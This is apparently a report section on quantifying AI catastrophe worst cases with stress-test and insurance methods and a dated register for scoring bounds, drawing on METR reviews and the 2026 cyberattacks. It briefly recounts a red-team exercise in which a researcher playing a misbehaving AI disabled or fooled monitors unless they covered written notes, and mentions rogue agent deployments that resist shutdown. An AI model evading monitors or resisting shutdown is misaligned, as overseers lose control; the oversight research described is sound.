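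In Carpenter and colleagues' model of observed, imagined and unimagined catastrophes, events can move only towards observation. Someone thinks of a new catastrophe, or an imagined one occurs. For each kind of event,

expected yearly loss = events per year × average loss per event

The risk people can estimate is the sum of the risks from observed and imagined events. Suppose observed events happen every two years and cost $1 billion each, while an imagined one would happen once in 50 years and cost $100 billion.

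| | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation of yearly losses |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events only | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Observed and imagined events | $2.5 billion | $14 billion |

An analyst who uses only history puts the average loss at a fifth of the full figure, and underestimates the spread of losses even more. Carpenter and colleagues also consider an analyst who has thought casually about some imagined events. If that analyst accounts for a quarter of the imagined risk, the estimated average loss rises to $1 billion. Neither figure includes events that nobody has thought of.

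In their procedure, an agency writes a detailed catastrophe scenario and gives it to a community of underwriters. The underwriters estimate its probability and cost, and update their estimates for real past events. The agency combines the results and publishes them with the scenario, then repeats the process with a new scenario for as long as the expected gains in accuracy and preparedness are worth the cost.

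The most useful scenarios include a point at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a toxic chemical and releases it on the New York subway. With this scenario written down, the authorities could consider monitoring requests to such models or watching supplies at laboratories.

Carpenter and colleagues want the scenario writers and underwriters to be independent of each other because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. They worry about a "red line event", whose expected loss is high enough for a regulator to delay or ban AI. If the people who wrote a terrifying scenario also estimated its probability, they could trigger a ban by mistake. Separate underwriters can examine the story sceptically and give it a very low probability. Repeating the exercise also helps, because one inflated estimate has half the weight in the average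 after two rounds but only a twentieth after 20.

The argument for independence is sensible, but the mathematics supports it less than it seems to. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters estimate larger catastrophes more accurately, though people have the least experience with the largest ones. They also assume that errors in estimated losses average out to zero, but more rounds of estimates wouldn't correct an error that all the underwriters share. The superforecasters of 2022 were independent of any scenario writers and still underestimated AI progress as a group.

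Another weakness of the proof that speculation reduces bias is that it measures bias against the speculators' own estimate. It shows that leaving out imagined events gives a lower number, not that the higher number is closer to the truth. The terrorism exercise is only a partial precedent. In it, insurers mainly estimate what an attack would cost, which they can work out from their policies. For AI, underwriters would also have to estimate how likely the event is, with no comparable records.

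Even so, the procedure would give assessors scenarios specific enough to dispute, which few assessors have now. Carpenter and colleagues think trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful. They warn that speculators may grow overconfident and forget how much they still haven't imagined, so the agency should state with every estimate that the figure excludes unimagined events.

### Objections

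*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyberattack study, accepts that AI has no history of catastrophic losses on which to base estimates, and relies on experts instead. The method is meant to cover all four risks in the EU's code, but its developers have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, where records of real incidents provide a starting point.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, let them discuss their disagreements, and asked again. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they differed more when the AI system could solve harder tasks. AI models simulating experts often predicted less harm with less uncertainty, especially for more capable systems. An assessor who used these models to save money would get a milder worst case for the systems the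 human experts were least sure about. Expert judgement can therefore support only a rough scenario, and a rougher one for engineered pandemics than for cyberattacks.

Adversaries present a different difficulty. A recession doesn't study a bank's defences, but an attacker does, so the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide. Nagaraj and Lee suggest judging scenarios by what they would cost the attacker, instead of by how unusual they are:

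worst case = the largest value of (expected harm − cost to the attacker)

If an attack's score is its harm minus its cost, in millions of dollars, an attack that does $50 million of harm and costs $45 million scores 5. One that does $20 million of harm and costs $1 million scores 19, so the assessor should worry about it more. This score suits rewordings that get harmful answers from AI models, because such rewordings are rare in ordinary use but cheap to find. It works less well for attackers who don't care about cost, and costs fall as AI improves. A misaligned AI could also adapt by choosing harms that people hadn't imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private.

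Publishing scenarios could also help attackers. Under Stelling and colleagues' criteria, companies should publish their risk models with dangerous information removed, and the Atlanta scenario shows that this can work. It specifies the radioactive material in the car but not how anyone obtained it, which insurers don't need to know. An AI developer could publish the outcome, period, probability and loss, and show the technical steps only to vetted reviewers. Outsiders then couldn't check whether those steps were realistic. The risk of helping attackers is a better reason for secrecy than the fear that banks will game a published test, but secrecy reduces outside scrutiny in both cases.

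Putting numbers on guesses can also make them look like measurements. Murray and colleagues share this concern and advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They publish the figures mainly to show where experts disagree, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for them to agree. Until the figures improve, the developer could use them to compare scenarios and find the assumptions that matter most, while stating any bound as a wide range.

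Finally, if assessors can always imagine something worse, they could end up forbidding everything. Carpenter and colleagues reply that a horrific scenario shouldn't automatically lead to the harshest regulation, because regulators should also consider its probability and how people would respond. But the decision then depends heavily on the probability. A $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $10 million a year if its yearly chance is one in a million, and $10 billion if it is one in 1,000, and nobody has the data to choose between them. When assessors can't defend a probability, a fixed rule for severity is the better protection against ever more extreme scenarios. The Fed's ranges work this way, since its staff can't make a recession harsher just because they can imagine a worse one.

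### What carries over from banking

AI assessors can use much of the same procedure, including floors, scenarios that move in different directions, reverse stress tests, and independent challenge by people with the skill and authority to find faults. Supervisors can also give every company the same scenario, which would make results easier to compare than they are now, when each company writes its own.

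The arithmetic carries over only in part. Nagaraj and Lee adapt the formula for loan losses to AI agents:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × how far the harm can spread

In banking, analysts often estimate such factors separately and multiply them. With AI, one attacker can cause the harmful action, hide it so that nobody repairs the damage, and gain access to more systems. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of all episodes and 98% of the worst 1%. Because the inputs were invented, the simulation illustrates how multiplying averages can understate harm, but not by how much in real systems. Spreading work across many agents gives little protection if they all run on the same model, because one flaw can affect them all.

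Capital is the main thing that doesn't carry over from banking to AI. A bank can hold $10 billion against any $10 billion loss, but an AI company can't use spare staff to recall stolen data, and money can't reverse a death. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that human review can't stop an irreversible action in time, which isn't true where a person must approve the action first. Insurance or a reserve fund could still do part of what capital does when money can repair the loss, as with some fraud.

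The Fed can compare the capital ratio its scenario produces with a minimum. For irreversible AI harms, an assessor would have to list the safeguards that must work to keep harm below the stated level, and give evidence that each would still work in the scenario.

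## How to check AI worst cases after the fact

An assessor who has written down the assumptions behind a worst case can later check which were wrong, if somebody kept the original wording. Companies do change the wording; for example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers changes since the previous report to two of its thresholds, one for new biological and chemical weapons and one for automated AI research.

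### A register of bounds

A register of bounds is a dated list of every bound an assessor has stated. Keeping one takes four steps:

1. Record each bound before the outcome, with a date for judging it and the rule for doing so.
2. Judge every bound when its date arrives, including those that held. "Undecided" is an acceptable result.
3. Sort each breach by cause.
4. Carry out a response that the assessor chose before the breach.

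A claim that Anthropic made in August 2026 shows why the rule has to come first. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's capability scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

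The claim held if the rule was to use METR's best estimate, but it is undecided if the whole interval had to lie below 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra, who works at METR, as thinking that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". All three readings are defensible because nobody had agreed on a rule. A register should also include the private version of a claim where one exists, since here it was noticeably less confident than the public one.

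### Twenty bounds

Suppose a register holds twenty 95% bounds whose deadlines have all passed. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect one breach. The table shows how often each number of breaches would occur if the outcomes were independent.

| Breaches in 20 | Bounds that hold 95% of the time | Bounds that hold 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 26% | 93% |
| Three or more | 8% | 79% |
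| Four or more | 1.6% | 59% |
| Five or more | 0.3% | 37% |

Four breaches is a reasonable trigger for action. This threshold would rarely penalise a sound forecaster, but it would miss 41% of forecasters whose bounds hold only 80% of the time.

Most AI bounds depend on how fast AI improves, however, so they tend to fail together. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an unusually fast period. In a fast period each of the sound forecaster's bounds fails 32% of the time, and otherwise each fails 2% of the time. The overall breach rate is still

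0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05

For the weaker forecaster, let the rates be 74% and 14%, which average 20%. The chance of four or more breaches is then:

| | Bounds that hold 95% of the time | Bounds that hold 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 1.6% | 59% |
| Shared dependence on the pace of AI | 9% | 37% |
| – if the pace was ordinary | 0.06% | 30% |
| – if the pace was fast | 92% | Almost 100% |

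Four breaches are 37 times as likely to come from the weaker forecaster if the outcomes are independent, but only four times as likely if they are correlated. With that correlation, these twenty bounds give about as much information about the breach rate as five independent ones.

Knowing the pace recovers much of the lost information. Four breaches in an ordinary period are strong evidence of poor forecasting, but four in a fast period barely help distinguish good forecasters from poor ones. An assessor should therefore enter a separate bound on the pace, with its own measure, and take the pace into account when judging the other bounds. The register should also include bounds that depend on other things, such as how often a safeguard blocks an attack, and should spread its dates over several years. Otherwise, a forecaster could look incompetent or excellent because of a single bad or quiet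 spring.

### Sorting breaches by cause

| Cause | How to check | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The number of breaches is normal and the outcome was just past the bound | Nothing yet |
| Margin too small | Breaches are too frequent, or outcomes land far past the bound | Widen the margin |
| Missing event | No path in the threat model leads to what happened | Add the path and search for others like it |
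| Harm misjudged | The threat model, given the actual capability, still predicts too little harm | Re-estimate that step |
| Failed condition | The condition failed by the rule written beforehand | State how often such conditions fail |
| Measurement | The outcome was outside the range of the test | Mark it undecided and build a better test |

Assessors can check whether they misjudged the harm by rerunning the threat model with the real inputs, as the Bank of England does in its evaluation reports.

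When an outcome is worse than the stated bound, assessors will usually prefer to blame a failed condition rather than too small a margin, because that leaves their method intact. Someone else should therefore classify the breaches, and any breach whose cause is unclear from the evidence should count against the margin. A bound whose condition failed should not count as having held either. If conditions failed for six of 20 bounds, people who relied on those six had no protection, even if the other 14 held.

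The number of undecided entries in the register may grow. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. If half the entries are undecided, nobody can use the register to show that their worst cases held, even if no entry is marked as a breach.

### What to score when the catastrophe never happens

When assessors can't test a bound by waiting for the outcome, as with engineered pandemics, they can check the smaller claims that a threat model usually implies.

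Suppose an attack needs three steps, and an assessor argues that each has at most a 10% chance of success once the steps before it have succeeded. The chance of a complete attack is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If a test shows that one step succeeds 40% of the time, the limit rises to one in 250. The assessor can then record that the 10% limit was breached and revise the worst case without waiting for a real attack.

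Capability projections are the easiest of these claims to check, because they have numbers and dates. Researchers can check a claim about how much AI helps people by running a trial, such as the laboratory trial with 153 beginners. They can check a claim about safeguards by attacking the safeguards. In one test, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. According to METR, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. An argued limit that relied on those monitors would therefore depend on whether a model has to write down its plans.

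Safeguards can also fail without anyone attacking them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous use, and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A register that listed "the classifier is working" as a separate claim would show a breach during those eleven months, even though a count of disasters would show nothing.

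All these proxies are limited by how well they track the harm. Every proxy can stay within its bound while an attacker uses a route that the threat model omits. Proxies can also overstate the risk, as when AI matched expert virologists on a written test but then gave beginners little help in the laboratory.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Incident counts come closer to the harm itself. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that on 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but gave no number. *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives a monthly count of data leaks through unauthorised access. The shares below leave out leaks whose size was still unknown.

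| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Share affecting over 100,000 people | Share affecting over 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to August | 961 | 6 | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| September | 303 | 10 | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 1 to 16 October | 830 | 52 | 7.1% | 3.5% |

According to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), companies filed two-thirds as many reports in 16 days as in the whole previous fiscal year, which had 1,256.

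At the end of September, an assessor writing a worst case for October could have assumed that monthly reports would double to 606. That would have looked generous, because reports had never risen by more than 29% in a month since April. Companies passed 606 reports by the middle of October.

It is less clear whether attacks rose fivefold. When attackers break into a contractor, the contractor and its clients may all report the same incident. If every October incident produced two reports and every September incident only one, the daily rate of incidents still rose about 2.6 times. But a contractor can have dozens of clients, and in December the news site Nippon.com reported a surge in leaks through contractors, in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The figures are also preliminary and exclude banks and telecoms companies. A register entry would have to specify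 whether it counted reports or attacks.

The Commission's table doesn't record how many attackers used AI, either. *Double Trouble* (2026), also from Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but it doesn't show how many would have happened without AI. Checking a bound on the added risk requires that number.

Few published threat models made a claim that these figures could test. Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the core threat models in its August report, a choice Mowshowitz (2026) calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The best candidate for such a test is the December 2025 estimate by Murray and colleagues that AI was already increasing the harm in seven of their nine cyberattack models, with no single factor responsible for most of the increase.

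The predicted direction was right, but the pattern looks different. In Japan, the number of reports rose far more than the share of large leaks, although leaks affecting over a million people did become more common. In Britain, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that their AI agents' tools gave them no new capability. They were combining hacking software built for security testing with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. So in both countries, the autumn seems to have brought mostly more attacks rather than better ones. The comparison is loose, though, because Murray and colleagues modelled particular kinds of attack and gave no total for Japan or Britain. Even a tenfold rise would not have exceeded any limit they published.

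The NCSC's own claims are harder to score. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November the agency's chief executive warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The warning gave no figure or end date, and it would not be proved wrong if the rise never happened. NCSC's *Cyber chief* has a more useful claim in its heading, that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Someone could judge that claim in November 2028 if the agency first defined what makes an attack "AI-powered".

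A register should also allow some months for evidence to arrive before a judge closes an entry. In early November, officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found software flaws. Three weeks later, the agency dated the rise to September. A judge who had closed the entry in October would have marked it wrongly.

### What METR's reviews check

METR does more outside checking of this kind than anyone else, and published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. It takes no payment for this work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access to their models.

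METR's reviews vary in what METR sees and who controls the result. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

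The February and March 2026 exercise went further. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential details METR could publish. No company could block the public report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its details. It also acknowledges that METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026.

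METR staff then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic alone, using internal data and about 15 interviews. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders can therefore record METR's conclusion but can't check most of the reasons for it.

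None of these exercises keeps a tally of which earlier bounds held. METR comes closest when it revisits a single judgement, as in its November finding that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A register should record both judgements, because recording only that the conclusion held would give Anthropic credit for an argument that its reviewer found inadequate.

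In the exercise with four developers, METR also forecast that "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission, would become substantially harder to shut down within months. If METR repeats the exercise using the same standard, it can check whether its forecast was right.

### What a breach should trigger

According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents of model misbehavior. OpenAI also added safeguards to Astra before releasing it, having classed the model as Critical. Slowing training and delaying a release until safeguards are ready are both possible responses to a breach. In the training case, though, the companies chose their response after the incidents, when they also knew what they would lose by slowing down.

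A schedule fixed in advance might look like this, with responses that grow with the number of breaches, as in the Basel zones:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One breach in 20 | Publish the cause |
| Two or three | Ask an outside reviewer to examine the method |
| Four or more | Widen all current bounds, and retest every model that the company cleared by the same method |
| Any breach far past its bound, or any failed safeguard | Restrict or withhold the affected models until the company has fixed the problem |

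The last row doesn't wait for a count, because a single failure can be serious enough by itself.

The size of the widening follows from the record. If the logarithms of the forecast errors follow a bell curve, a 95% bound should lie 1.645 standard deviations above the central forecast. Bounds that hold only 80% of the time lie 0.842 above it. The margin therefore has to grow by

1.645 / 0.842 ≈ 1.95

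on the logarithmic scale. A worst case that was three times the central forecast would become 3^1.95, or about 8.5 times. This is a much bigger correction than the Basel Committee's largest increase of one third, because AI forecasts miss by multiples.

### How scoring could backfire

An assessor who wants a clean record can state a worst case of 1,000 hours and never see a breach. Counting breaches rewards this. Statisticians avoid the problem with the quantile loss, which also charges for excess width. For a 95% bound u and an outcome x,

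loss = 0.95 × (x − u) if x is above u

loss = 0.05 × (u − x) if x is below u

In the long run, a forecaster gets the lowest average loss by stating the true 95th percentile. The table gives distances in doublings for a hypothetical outcome, a time horizon of 10 hours.

| Stated bound | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Breached | 0.31 |
| 13 hours | Held | 0.02 |
| 40 hours | Held | 0.10 |
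| 1,000 hours | Held | 0.33 |

The absurdly wide bound scores slightly worse than the one that failed. Scoring works only for numerical bounds, so it can't be applied to a claim such as "very low". Cotra argues that companies' current safety claims are mostly too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. A register can at least list such claims as unscorable and publish how many each company makes. A wide bound should not always count as evasion, since an assessor who knows little ought to state one.

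A breach can also be harmless, and a company that delays a model because of one may lose months for nothing. Because an early warning has to come before the danger, many warnings will not be followed by harm. In the example with shared dependence, a sound forecaster reaches four breaches 9% of the time. If the response were an eight-week delay, false alarms would add an average of about five days for each round of 20 bounds. A developer might accept that for models that could help kill thousands of people and reject it for lesser harms. A false alarm would waste less time if the developer started with a review instead of a delay.

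The strongest objection is that developers may stop publishing numbers. They take part in METR's exercises voluntarily, and METR offered to let them withdraw silently. A company that promises specific responses to specific breaches also gives California more grounds to fine it than one that promises to act "as appropriate". Regulators could remove the advantage of vagueness by requiring every developer to state bounds.

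Until then, a company could keep its register private and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The company could still reveal only the entries that held, so an outside evaluator would need the full list from the start.
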